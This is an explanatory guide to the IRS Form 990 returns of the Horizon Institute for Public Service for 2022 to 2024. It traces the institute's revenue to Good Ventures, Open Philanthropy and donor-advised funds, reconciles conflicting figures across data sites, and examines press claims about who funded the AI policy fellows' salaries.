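# The Horizon Institute for Public Service's finances in its IRS Form 990 returns

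## What Horizon does, and how to find and read its tax returns

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and pays for them to work on policy. Its main program is the Horizon Fellowship, which co-founder and executive director Remco Zwetsloot described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly virtual training. They then talk to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. Rutgers advertised the same basic terms in 2026 for fellows starting in 2027.

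The program has grown quickly. According to Horizon's early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, it had made more than 80 placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows to come that year. Horizon also offers workshops, career coaching and a career-advice website, but most of its money goes to the fellowship.

The fellowship is older than Horizon. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, started it in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Applications closed in September 2021 and placements began in 2022. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had no experience running a nonprofit and no 501(c)(3) (a tax-exempt US charity), so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project while he ran it, and the plan was always to spin it off.

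Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort. Its list has 15 fellows, at hosts that include the Brookings Institution, the Department of Health and Human Services and the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The money went to individual fellows, to some of their hosts, and to other costs of the program. The original call for applicants from Open Philanthropy has more on the mechanics: some fellows would get a scholarship grant directly, and others would draw their pay through a think tank or partner organization. So this spending came before Horizon had finances of its own, and anyone adding up the cost of the fellowship since it began has to count it separately from Horizon's returns. (Open Philanthropy does not itemize the "other costs", so a small overlap with Horizon's 2022 revenue is possible.)

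### Finding the returns

Most US charities above a modest size file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and the public can read it. The safest way to find Horizon's is to search by its Employer Identification Number (EIN), 87-4657441. Searching by name can lead to a different charity, such as the one on ProPublica's page *Horizon Education Network*.

Three sites carry the returns themselves:

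- ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has a page for each organization, under its EIN. It covers returns that the IRS processed in 2012 or later. ProPublica warns that the data may leave out an amended return.
- Candid, the nonprofit behind GuideStar, keeps PDF copies of the forms.
- The IRS has its own search page for tax-exempt organizations. Charity Navigator links to it and advises entering either the name or the EIN, without the hyphen, in the "Search Term" field.

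Several other sites republish numbers from the returns. They are convenient, and most of the totals below come from two of them, Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The sites also contain errors. Lucido's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists total expenses of $0 for 2023, a year in which Horizon spent $4.2 million. 501c3 Lookup's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a fiscal year ending in November, but the 2022 return covers January 1 to December 31.

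Grantable mislabels Horizon's return as a Form 990-PF, the version for private foundations. Horizon is a public charity and files the ordinary Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, whose heading excludes private foundations. The difference matters for tracing money because a private foundation has to disclose its large donors and every grant it pays, while a public charity discloses neither in full.

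Returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 are public. It is less clear whether the 2025 return is. It was due in May 2026 or, with the usual six-month extension, on November 16 (the 15th was a Sunday). Grantable had no 2025 figures for Horizon in April 2026 and Siviq had none in June, but both dates were well before the extended deadline. Some other organizations' 2025 returns were online by September, such as the one in ProPublica's *Horan Family Foundation Inc*. Horizon's past filing dates don't indicate whether it has filed for 2025 either. According to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the IRS received the 2022 return on September 12, 2023, four months after the ordinary deadline, and the 2023 return on April 29, 2024, two weeks before it.

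The comparisons here therefore stop at 2024, and a reader in December 2026 or later should look for a newer return first. Readers can avoid the publication delay by asking Horizon for a copy, since a charity must give its recent returns to anyone who asks. On its 2022 form, Horizon ticked "upon request" as the way to get one.

### The parts of the form that matter

Form 990 has a dozen numbered parts, plus lettered schedules that an organization attaches only if they apply to it. The 2022 return is a good one to learn on because it contains so little. The last column below comes from Siviq's field-by-field copy.

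| Part or schedule | Contents | Horizon's 2022 return |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | Totals: revenue (line 12), expenses (line 18), assets (line 20), liabilities (line 21), net assets (line 22) | Revenue of $11,937,990 and expenses of $222,005 |
| Part VII | Pay and weekly hours of officers, directors and the best-paid staff | Two paid officers and an unpaid secretary |
| Part IX | Expenses by type, split between programs, management and fundraising | $178,970, $39,367 and $3,668 |
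| Part X | Balance sheet at the start and end of the year | Zero at the start, $11,807,526 in assets at the end |
| Schedule A | Test of whether the charity has broad enough public support | Attached, with the box ticked for a charity in its first five years |
| Schedule B | Large donors and what each gave | Attached, but every field in the public copy reads "restricted" |
| Schedule I | Grants of more than $5,000 to US organizations, and grants to individuals | Absent, since Horizon made no grants that year |
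| Schedule J | More detail on pay, usually for people who receive over $150,000 | Absent |
| Schedule O | Written explanations of answers elsewhere on the form | Attached, with a breakdown of professional fees |

Net assets, on line 22, are what the organization owns minus what it owes.

Horizon also ticked the box for accrual accounting, which means it records income when it becomes entitled to it and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when cash moves. If a donor promises a charity $3 million over three years without conditions, the charity records roughly the whole amount as revenue in the year of the promise. Its next two returns then include the spending but no matching income, so it can appear to run a loss even when it is spending the money as the donor intended. If the donor attaches conditions, the charity records the revenue as it meets them.

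Accrual accounting made a visible difference to Horizon's 2022 expenses but almost none to its revenue. Horizon booked $11,937,990 of revenue that year, having received several years' worth of spending money at once. On December 31 it held $11,807,331 in cash and was owed another $195. It had paid out the remaining $130,464. Its expenses came to $222,005 because they also included $91,541 in bills it had not yet paid.

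A funder and a recipient can also report the same grant under different years. Grantable lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, under 2023. Horizon cannot have recorded it that year, because its contributions for all of 2023 were $3,930,916. The grant fits only in 2022. Different fiscal years could explain the mismatch, or Grantable may assign years in its own way. A grant that seems to be missing from one year's return is often in the return for the year before or after.

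### The totals, 2022 to 2024

| Year | Revenue (Part I, line 12) | Expenses (Part I, line 18) | Total assets (Part I, line 20) | Net assets (Part I, line 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,807,526 | $11,715,985 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 | $11,876,590 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 | $19,945,170 |

Siviq and Grantable agree to the dollar on revenue, expenses and total assets in all three years, and Cause IQ matches them for 2023, which is decent evidence that the sites copied the numbers correctly. Because all three sites draw on the same filings, their agreement doesn't show that Horizon's figures were right, and Horizon reported that its 2022 accounts were not independently audited. The net assets figures come from Siviq alone, but they equal total assets minus liabilities in every year, as they should.

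Horizon's revenue fell by 64% in 2023 and then tripled in 2024, mostly because of when a few large gifts arrived. It spent only $222,005 in 2022 because it was still setting up. Open Philanthropy was paying for that year's fellows, and Horizon described its own fellowship work as screening and reviewing applications. A third of that year's spending went to consultants. In 2023 Horizon began to cover the program's costs itself and spent $4.2 million, and in 2024 its spending rose by 24%. Two full years are only weak evidence of steady growth. Over the three years, Horizon took in $29.4 million and spent $9.7 million, and most of the difference was still on its balance sheet at the end of 2024.

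In the table, the change in net assets does not always equal revenue minus expenses. In 2024, revenue exceeded expenses by $7,847,959, but net assets grew by $8,068,580, which is $220,621 more. The gap was $24,171 in 2023, and there was none in 2022. This is probably not an error, because some changes in value, such as gains on investments that the owner has not yet sold, are recorded directly in net assets rather than as revenue. Readers can check this in Part XI of the form, which reconciles the two amounts.

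### The $2.66 million first year

According to an editor's note in the Chronicle's November 30, 2023 interview, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon's return for 2022, the year it was created, lists spending of $222,005, about a twelfth of that amount.

The obvious explanation is that they cover different periods. The return covers calendar 2022, but Horizon was barely operating for most of that year. 501c3 Lookup dates its establishment to September 2022, which is probably when the IRS recognized it. Salaries seem to have started around the beginning of October. Each of the two paid officers received $33,750 in 2022 and, according to Charity Navigator, $135,692 in 2023. At roughly the same rate of pay, the 2022 amount covers three months.

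If the first year ran from October 2022 to September 2023, at most $222,005 of the $2.66 million can come from 2022. The other $2.44 million or more, 58% of Horizon's spending in calendar year 2023, has to come from the first nine months of 2023. Had Horizon spent evenly through 2023, those nine months would have cost about $3.16 million, bringing the twelve-month total to about $3.4 million, well above $2.66 million. So if the $2.66 million figure is right, spending must have been heavier towards the end of 2023. That is plausible for a program in its first full year, especially if many of the fellows started work mid-year. A few large grants to other organizations, booked before or after the end of September, could also change the total by several hundred thousand dollars.

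So different periods can explain the gap. But $222,005 multiplied by twelve is $2,664,060, which rounds to the Chronicle's $2.66 million, so someone may have mistaken the 2022 total for a monthly figure and annualized it. The match could be chance, since a random amount rounded to the nearest $10,000 would fall on some whole multiple of $222,005 about one time in 22. Still, twelve is the multiple this mistake would produce. The 2022 return was the only one that existed when the article came out, as the 2023 return did not reach the IRS until the following April. The Chronicle must therefore have either derived its figure from the $222,005 or got it from somewhere other than a return, most likely Horizon itself.

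The annual returns contain no monthly figures, so they cannot show which of these happened. Horizon's internal accounts for late 2022 and 2023 would show it. The figure to cite for calendar 2022 is $222,005, and the $2.66 million does not belong in the same series as the annual totals.

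## Tracing the revenue to its donors

The public copy of Horizon's return omits the names of its large donors, but private foundations publish their grants on Form 990-PF, and public charities publish most of theirs on Schedule I. Individuals and companies don't file a public list of their gifts, so a direct gift from one of them appears only on Horizon's Schedule B, where the donor's name is redacted.

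Data sites already list many of the grants to Horizon. Grantable lists 13 grants from 11 funders, worth $30.1 million in total. Granted's *Horizon Institute For Public Service*, which covers only private foundations' returns, lists four funders and about $12 million, so a search limited to foundations misses more than half of the money. Each grant still needs to be checked against Horizon's own totals, because one of the largest does not fit within them.

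### 2022: a single large donor

The amounts on Schedule A are public, and for 2022 they are enough to work out how many large donors Horizon had and what they gave.

To keep one rich donor from passing as "the public", Schedule A counts each donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The charity adds up everything above that limit, across all its donors, and reports the sum. (Gifts from governments and from other publicly supported charities count in full.) Siviq has these figures from Horizon's 2022 return:

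- Total support: $11,937,990
- Large donors' gifts in excess of the 2% limit: $11,599,230
- Public support: $338,760

The limit was 2% of $11,937,990, or about $238,760 per donor. Donors who exceeded it gave a combined $11,599,230 above the limit, plus $238,760 each. Two such donors would have given $12,076,750, more than Horizon received in total. So exactly one donor exceeded the limit, giving $11,837,990, and the other $100,000 came from somewhere else.

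Schedule B is also consistent with this, though it is weaker evidence. Siviq's copy has redacted fields for only one contributor, and a charity in Horizon's position may leave out donors below the 2% limit, but the redaction could have merged several entries into one.

The large gift matches a payment of $11,837,990 to Horizon for "general support" in Good Ventures Foundation's Form 990-PF, the annual return for private foundations. All eight digits match, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Form 990-PF identifies recipients by name and address, without an EIN. It gives Horizon's address as 1638 R St NW in Washington, while Horizon's 2022 return gives 1333 New Hampshire Ave NW. Horizon ticked the "address change" box on that return, which probably explains the difference.

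The remaining $100,000 exactly matches a 2022 grant for "project support" that Grantable attributes to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can lobby more freely than a charity. According to Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, its president in 2022 was Cari Tuna, and its directors included Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's two co-CEOs. The fund's fiscal year is the calendar year, so the dates fit, though a round $100,000 is a less distinctive match than $11,837,990. Readers can check the match against Schedule I of the fund's 2022 return, available through ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* (EIN 81-2644663).

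This agrees with Zwetsloot's account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, where he said that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon "launch grants", in the plural. All of Horizon's 2022 revenue can therefore be traced to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Only 2.8% of it counted as public support. A charity normally needs a third, but that test does not apply in its first five years.

### Why the Good Ventures grant has three different dates

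Good Ventures' return for the fiscal year from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023 lists the Horizon grant among those "paid during the year". Horizon had the cash by December 31, 2022, so Good Ventures must have paid it in the second half of 2022.

Grantable dates the grant to 2023, the year in which Good Ventures' fiscal year ended. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists it under 2024 and places Horizon in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That page gives the foundation's assets as $5.86 billion, the figure on its return for the year to June 2023, so both sites are listing the same payment. Someone combining the sites could easily count one grant two or three times.

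### 2023: almost all of the contributions are unexplained

All of Horizon's 2022 revenue came from contributions. In 2023, according to Cause IQ, its $4,351,283 of revenue consisted of $3,930,916 in contributions, $418,903 in investment income and $1,464 in miscellaneous revenue. Horizon started the year with $11.8 million in cash, so most of the investment income was probably earned on Good Ventures' money.

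Grantable lists three other grants under 2023: $125,000 from the Guardian of Angels Foundation, $10,000 from the Maurice Amado Foundation and $5,000 from the Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust. They total $140,000, or 3.6% of the year's contributions. Grantable lists no source under 2023 for the remaining $3,790,916.

Some of this revenue may have come from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists only one grant payment to Horizon, so any further payment in calendar 2023 would have come in the second half. It would appear in the next return, for the year to June 2024, which is available through ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The earlier return separately lists grants approved for future payment, and Horizon would have recorded any such grant as revenue before the money arrived if the promise was unconditional.

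Readers can also check the grant databases of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, whose database can be downloaded as a spreadsheet. A web search finds no Coefficient Giving page on a grant to Horizon, not even for the $11.8 million, so the lack of a page is poor evidence that there were no later grants.

Schedule A of Horizon's 2023 return offers a better test because it combines 2022 and 2023. Total support for the two years should be $16,289,273, so the 2% limit should be about $325,785. If Good Ventures gave nothing more, its gifts would exceed that limit by about $11,512,205. A higher total excess on the form would mean that Good Ventures gave again, or that another individual, company or private foundation gave more than $325,785. If the total excess is $11,512,205, the unexplained money came from public charities or smaller donors.

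### 2024: large gifts through donor-advised funds

Revenue in 2024 was $13,091,933. About $532,000 of that was investment income, according to Grantable, which leaves roughly $12.56 million in contributions, assuming that Horizon had no other significant income. Grantable's list covers $11,545,576 of this, or 92%:

| Funder | Amount listed under 2024 | Kind of funder |
|---|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | Donor-advised fund sponsor |
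| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | Donor-advised fund sponsor |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $300,000 | Donor-advised fund sponsor |
| Guardian of Angels Foundation | $125,000 | Private foundation |
| Giving What We Can USA | $104,741 | Public charity that passes on donations |
| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $75,000 | Private foundation |
| Maurice Amado Foundation | $15,000 | Private foundation |

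The match is good, but it is little help in identifying the donors. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants from the account. The money legally belongs to the sponsor, so the sponsor's return lists the sponsor as the source of the grant. Horizon's unredacted Schedule B would probably list the sponsor too.

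About 89% of Horizon's 2024 contributions seem to have come through such sponsors. A sponsor can combine all its grants to one recipient on a single line of Schedule I, so the $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust could be one person's gift or the sum of many. The grant's stated purpose is "health", which is presumably the sponsor's own category and not a description of Horizon's work.

Donor-advised funds may also explain why some known supporters are missing from the lists. The Chronicle named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter in November 2023, but Grantable lists no grant under that name. If the fund is an account at a sponsor, its gift would appear under the sponsor's name.

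The years of these grants are also uncertain. If Vanguard Charitable's fiscal year also ends in June, and Grantable labels it the way it labels Good Ventures' year, "2024" covers July 2023 to June 2024. The $3,398,603 could then be part of Horizon's 2023 revenue and account for most of the $3.79 million gap. Only part of National Philanthropic Trust's $7.5 million could fit in 2023. Moving a grant between the two years changes how closely the grants match each year's revenue, but not the total.

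### The Silicon Valley Community Foundation grant does not fit

Grantable also lists a $6,451,344 grant from Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, for "education", and Cause IQ lists the same grant. It cannot be additional revenue for 2022, because Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund already account for all of that year's revenue.

Different fiscal years can't explain this discrepancy. The grant is larger than all of Horizon's 2023 contributions, and only about $1.01 million of the 2024 contributions is unmatched. The unmatched contributions from both years total about $4.81 million, which is $1.65 million less than the grant. So unless another entry on the list is wrong, at least a quarter of the $6.45 million is missing from Horizon's revenue for 2022 to 2024.

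The foundation may have made a multi-year grant with conditions and reported the full amount in 2022, while Horizon recorded it in stages, with some still to come after 2024. That would explain the missing 2023 donor, but it would also mean that the foundation supplied practically all the unmatched money in both years. Alternatively, the amount or the recipient may be wrong. Because two sites have the same figure, any mistake is more likely to be in the foundation's return than in either site's copying.

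Schedule I of the foundation's 2022 return should help, since it lists each recipient's EIN and amount. The return can be found by searching for the foundation's own EIN, 20-5205488, which appears on Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule from an earlier return. The $6.45 million should stay out of any total until someone has checked Schedule I. Grantable's $30.1 million total includes it, which is why that total exceeds the roughly $28.4 million Horizon received in contributions.

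### How much came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

The table uses Grantable's years, except that it puts the Good Ventures grant in 2022, and leaves out the Silicon Valley Community Foundation grant.

| Year | Contributions | Traced to Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Matched to other funders | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $11,937,990 (100%) | $0 | $0 |
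| 2023 | $3,930,916 | $0 (0%) | $140,000 | $3,790,916 |
| 2024 | About $12.56 million | $0 (0%) | $11,545,576 | About $1.01 million |
| Total | About $28.43 million | $11,937,990 (42%) | $11,685,576 | About $4.81 million |

The total is 41% of all revenue, including investment income. These figures are minimums. The zeros for 2023 and 2024 mean that no grant has been matched to Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy in those years, though they may still have given money.

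The maximum share is much higher, because only $350,000 of the three-year total is matched to other private foundations. Everything else after 2022 came through sponsors and pass-through charities or has no match, so on the funders' returns alone the share could be anywhere from 42% to almost 99%. The top of that range is implausible because Horizon has other known supporters, but the returns don't provide enough information to narrow it much. Good Ventures answered "no" on its return for the year to June 2023 when asked whether it had given to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised, which is slight evidence against hidden gifts. That answer doesn't cover later years or any personal gifts from Moskovitz and Tuna.

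The table also leaves out the $2.87 million for the 2022 cohort. Including it would raise Open Philanthropy's share of the fellowship's funding.

### Politico's claim about the fellows' salaries

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the claim a few days later without new financial evidence.

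The claim is correct for the first cohort, whose fellowships Open Philanthropy funded directly. Good Ventures was still making such payments in the year to June 2023. Its return includes $92,000 to the Brookings Institution for fellowships for AI experts and $45,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies for "tech policy fellow support". Smaller fellowship grants to three other think tanks that hosted 2022 fellows bring the total to $200,129.

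Whether Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of fellows who started in 2023 depends on what counts as funding a salary. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the plan had been for Horizon to pay fellows directly once it had its own legal entity. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave at least 75% of all donations to Horizon up to the end of 2023, so it is fair to call Open Philanthropy the main funder of the organization that paid these salaries.

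The returns don't show which donor's money paid a particular salary, however. Good Ventures gave general support, and Horizon reported that none of its net assets at the end of 2022 had donor restrictions. Horizon's revenue in 2023 also slightly exceeded its expenses, so in principle it could have paid that year's fellows entirely from new contributions and investment income. The identities of most of the new contributors aren't public.

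If anything, Politico understated the money involved. It gave only one figure for the fellowship, nearly $3 million for the 2022 cohort. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since then, calling the number "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. When the article appeared, Good Ventures had already paid Horizon $11.8 million, four times the published figure. Cause IQ did not add that grant to its page until August 2024, ten months after the article.

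The critics cited by Politico were more concerned with influence than with the amounts. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide Open Philanthropy's role, and he called for full disclosure.

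Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and that it operates independently of Open Philanthropy. In the Chronicle interview the following month, he said that Horizon has a written fundraising policy specifying that it works independently of its donors, and that it turns down money from anyone who seems to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

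The unrestricted grant is consistent with that reply, but a funder can have influence without a written restriction, especially when it has supplied all of an organization's starting money. Politico also found a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, before Horizon ran the program on its own. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates did not need any particular worldview. Horizon's fellowship page no longer included that wording when Politico published its article. Tax returns don't cover how Horizon selects or places fellows, so they can't settle the dispute over independence.

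They are relevant, however, to Skaggs's call for disclosure. Good Ventures gave in its own name, and anyone can find its 2022 grant. Most of the 2024 money came through sponsors that do not reveal their donors, so the public knows less about who funds Horizon now than about who paid to launch it.

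## Working out what was spent on fellows and on grants to other organizations

Horizon's money can reach a fellow in several ways, each reported on a different line of the return. Horizon can employ the fellow and pay wages. It can pay a stipend to a fellow it doesn't employ, which counts as a grant to an individual on the form. It can also give a grant to another organization, which then pays the fellow. That organization may be the fellow's host or a nonprofit intermediary that runs fellowships and pays fellows while they work elsewhere.

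| Route | Line in Part IX | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a host or an intermediary | Line 1 | $0 | About $1.09 million | About $147,000 |
| Stipend, as a grant to an individual | Line 2 | $0 | Not on the data sites | Not on the data sites |
| Wages of employees other than officers | Line 7 | $0 | Not on the data sites | Not on the data sites |
| Training, and fees to fellows working as contractors | Line 11g (which also includes consultants) | $110,212 | Not on the data sites | Not on the data sites |

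The missing amounts are on page 10 of each return. Siviq's detailed copy covers only 2022, and the other data sites leave out these lines. Subtracting the known amounts from total expenses would not give the missing ones, because the total also includes staff pay, rent and travel. The 2023 and 2024 amounts for line 1 come from the sites' data on individual grants, which can omit small grants, so the amounts on the returns could be slightly higher.

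Line 13 of Part I, on the front page of the return, combines grants to organizations and grants to individuals. If that total is well above $1.09 million for 2023 or $147,000 for 2024, the difference is probably stipends.

Part II of the IRS's *Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), the version for 2024 returns, lists each organization that received a grant. Part III covers individuals, but it gives only the number of recipients and the amount for each kind of assistance. It could therefore show how many fellows received stipends, but not who they were.

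In newer returns, line 2 may include more than the fellowship. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, which offers participants up to $50,000 each for things like unpaid policy internships and courses, according to a listing on the jobs site Rise.

In 2022, when Horizon was mainly screening applicants, it spent $170,734 on the fellowship and $8,236 on written career advice. The fellowship spending included $35,000 for "fellow training and education", the only amount on the 2022 return that was clearly spent on fellows.

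### The 2023 grants

Horizon made seven grants to organizations in 2023. Cause IQ names the three largest:

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists (FAS) | $543,982 | Fellowship grant | Intermediary |
| TechCongress Foundation | $240,000 | Fellowship grant | Intermediary |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | $150,000 | General support | Unclear |
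| Four others | About $152,000 in total | Not on the data sites | Unknown |

The 2023 total of about $1.09 million is inferred from other figures. Grantable reports $147,000 in grants for 2024, a fall of 86.5%, which puts 2023 at roughly $1.09 million. It also reports that the number of grants fell by 71.4% to two, so there must have been seven in 2023. The total can be checked separately against Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reports that FAS received 44% of everything Horizon has granted. That implies about $1.24 million over both years and, after subtracting the 2024 grants, about $1.09 million for 2023.

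FAS fits the description of an intermediary best. According to Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, FAS had placed 50 fellows in federal agencies by mid-2023, and the Department of Agriculture was paying it to run a fellowship on food systems. FAS's job advert *Congressional Fellow* describes its Impact Fellows as working inside existing government teams. FAS also does its own policy work, so it could also have hosted a Horizon fellow.

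TechCongress is also an intermediary, since it places technologists in congressional offices. AAAS has long run a fellowship for scientists in agencies and Congress, but Horizon's grant to AAAS was for general support, so it is weaker evidence that Horizon was paying for particular fellows.

Even the two "fellowship grants" may not have paid for Horizon's own fellows. FAS and TechCongress select fellows themselves, and Horizon could have been supporting their programs. The amounts don't show which is true. At the $105,000 base pay that Zwetsloot cited to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023, the FAS grant would cover about five fellows for a year and the TechCongress grant about two. The FAS amount is oddly precise for a donation and looks more like a bill for specific costs. Schedule I includes a question about how charities monitor their grants, and Horizon's answer may help show whose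 fellows the money supported.

The four smaller grants could have gone to think tanks that employed fellows, as some of Open Philanthropy's money did in 2022. Part II of the 2023 Schedule I lists the recipients. But Schedule I is a poor guide to where fellows work, because most hosts will never appear in it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the State and Commerce departments and both chambers of Congress among the places where fellows have worked, and none of them needs a grant from Horizon to take on a fellow.

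### How outside money can support government work

Federal law generally bars executive-branch employees from taking a private salary for their government work, so these placements need a legal basis. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identifies that basis as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Under that act, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a state government, a university or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, and can extend the assignment by up to two more. The person can stay on the outside employer's payroll, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost.

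The regulations add two conditions that matter for a young organization. The agency must certify that the nonprofit qualifies, and the person must already have worked at the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days. An established fellowship program may already have its certification and agency agreements, which would be a good reason for Horizon to work through FAS in its first full year, but the returns don't give Horizon's reasons.

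The Washington Examiner applies the same act to fellows in Congress, which seems to be a mistake. The act's definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or committees. Those offices take fellows under each chamber's ethics and administrative rules. House guidance describes a fellow as someone who serves temporarily, as part of an established educational program, while a sponsoring employer keeps paying them.

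Senate Rule 41 lets an office use a privately paid person full time for more than 90 days a year if that person agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the work lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must also report who is paying the person and how much. Such a report would be better evidence than the tax return for a particular Senate fellow, because it would show whether the pay came from Horizon or from an intermediary.

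### Why grants fell while spending rose

Horizon made only two grants in 2024, worth about $146,800 together. Grants to organizations went from about 26% of its spending to 3%.

The data sites don't name the two recipients, but they can't include FAS, TechCongress or AAAS, because Impala's all-time totals for those three match their 2023 grants. Their absence accounts for $934,000 of the roughly $939,000 drop. Impala also lists eight grantees for 2024, which is impossible with two grants but makes sense for both years combined. The two years had nine grants in total, so one of the smaller 2023 recipients probably received a second one.

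Meanwhile, spending on everything other than these grants grew by 63%, from about $3.13 million to $5.10 million. The obvious explanation is that Horizon stopped paying fellows through other organizations and began paying them directly. That would match the plan Levine described to Politico.

Accounting could explain part of the fall instead, because Horizon would have recorded the full amount of any unconditional two-year grant in 2023. Horizon owed only $18,690 in total at the end of that year, so it had no large unpaid promises to FAS or anyone else, but it could still have paid for two years in advance. And if the 2023 grants supported other organizations' own fellows, Horizon may have decided not to renew them, and the fall would then be unrelated to how it paid its own fellows.

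### Did Horizon start paying fellows directly?

Probably, but it seems to have started before 2024, and mostly with stipends instead of wages.

In 2022 Horizon paid no wages to anyone but its officers, according to Give Freely's *Horizon Institute For Public Service*. Cause IQ lists 11 employees for 2023. On Form 990, that number includes everyone who received a wage statement for the year, even people who left or joined partway through. Two of the 11 were the founders, so at most nine were fellows, and probably fewer, since Horizon had other staff to pay. Politico counted more than a dozen fellows in October 2023, so the payroll can't have covered all of them.

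The pay data for 2023 support the same conclusion. A charity must list up to five employees, besides its officers, who earned more than $100,000 from it. Charity Navigator and Lucido list pay only for the founders, who received $135,692 each. The other nine employees therefore earned at most $100,000 each, so the whole payroll was at most about $1.17 million.

That leaves almost $2 million of the $3.13 million that did not go to other organizations. Payroll taxes, benefits, training, travel and an office would have used some of it, but $2 million is a lot for an organization with 11 employees. The most likely explanation is that Horizon was already paying many fellows as non-employees, which would make line 2 of the 2023 return large. If line 2 is zero, this reasoning is wrong and line 11g is the next line to check.

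The 2024 return shows that Horizon employed at least one fellow directly. Grantable's copy of Part VII lists a person with the title "Fellow (thru Dec 2024)" who worked 40 hours a week and was paid $120,956, about what a $105,000 base and a $16,000 health stipend would add up to.

The rest of the list suggests that this person is not one example out of many. Part VII has room for only the five best-paid employees who are not officers, and in 2024 all five places were full. The other four were Horizon's own staff, the lowest-paid of whom received $103,747, so any other fellow on the payroll must have earned no more than that. Someone on the $105,000 base for the whole of 2024 would have earned slightly more and taken the last place.

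Fellows who started or finished mid-year could have been on the payroll without making the list. Placements usually begin in the summer, so a one-year fellow's pay is split between two calendar years, perhaps evenly. In 2023, too, even a well-paid fellow who began in August would have received less than $100,000 that year. The employee count for 2024, on line 5 of Part I, would help show how many fellows were employees. If it is close to the number of Horizon's staff, few were, and if it is 30 or 40, most were.

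Horizon's call for applicants, as reproduced in Opportunity Desk (2025), offers a "stipend" in one place and a "full-time salary and benefits" in another. The next year's call, in Opportunity Desk (2026), offers a "benefits-equivalent stipend", which one would expect an organization to pay people outside its own benefits plan. Neither call can substitute for the amounts reported on lines 2 and 7.

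### Advertised pay and the cost of a cohort

The pay that Horizon advertises has risen faster for experienced fellows than for junior ones:

| When advertised | Fellow | Junior fellow | Senior fellow | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $105,000 | $70,000 | None | Health-insurance stipend, some professional development |
| 2025, for the 2026 cohort | $113,000 | $75,000 | None | $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development, up to $3,000 for relocation |
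| 2026, for the 2027 cohort | $130,000 | $78,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 in place of benefits |

The 2025 extras come from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, and the 2026 call may include extras other than the benefits stipend. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no PhD, and can work only at think tanks. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added in 2026, typically have at least 12 years of experience.

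In 2023 Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The standard rate has since risen by 24%, and more than half of that increase came in the latest call. Only the 2023 rates help much in reading the returns now public, because the $113,000 and $130,000 rates apply to cohorts that start in 2026 and 2027.

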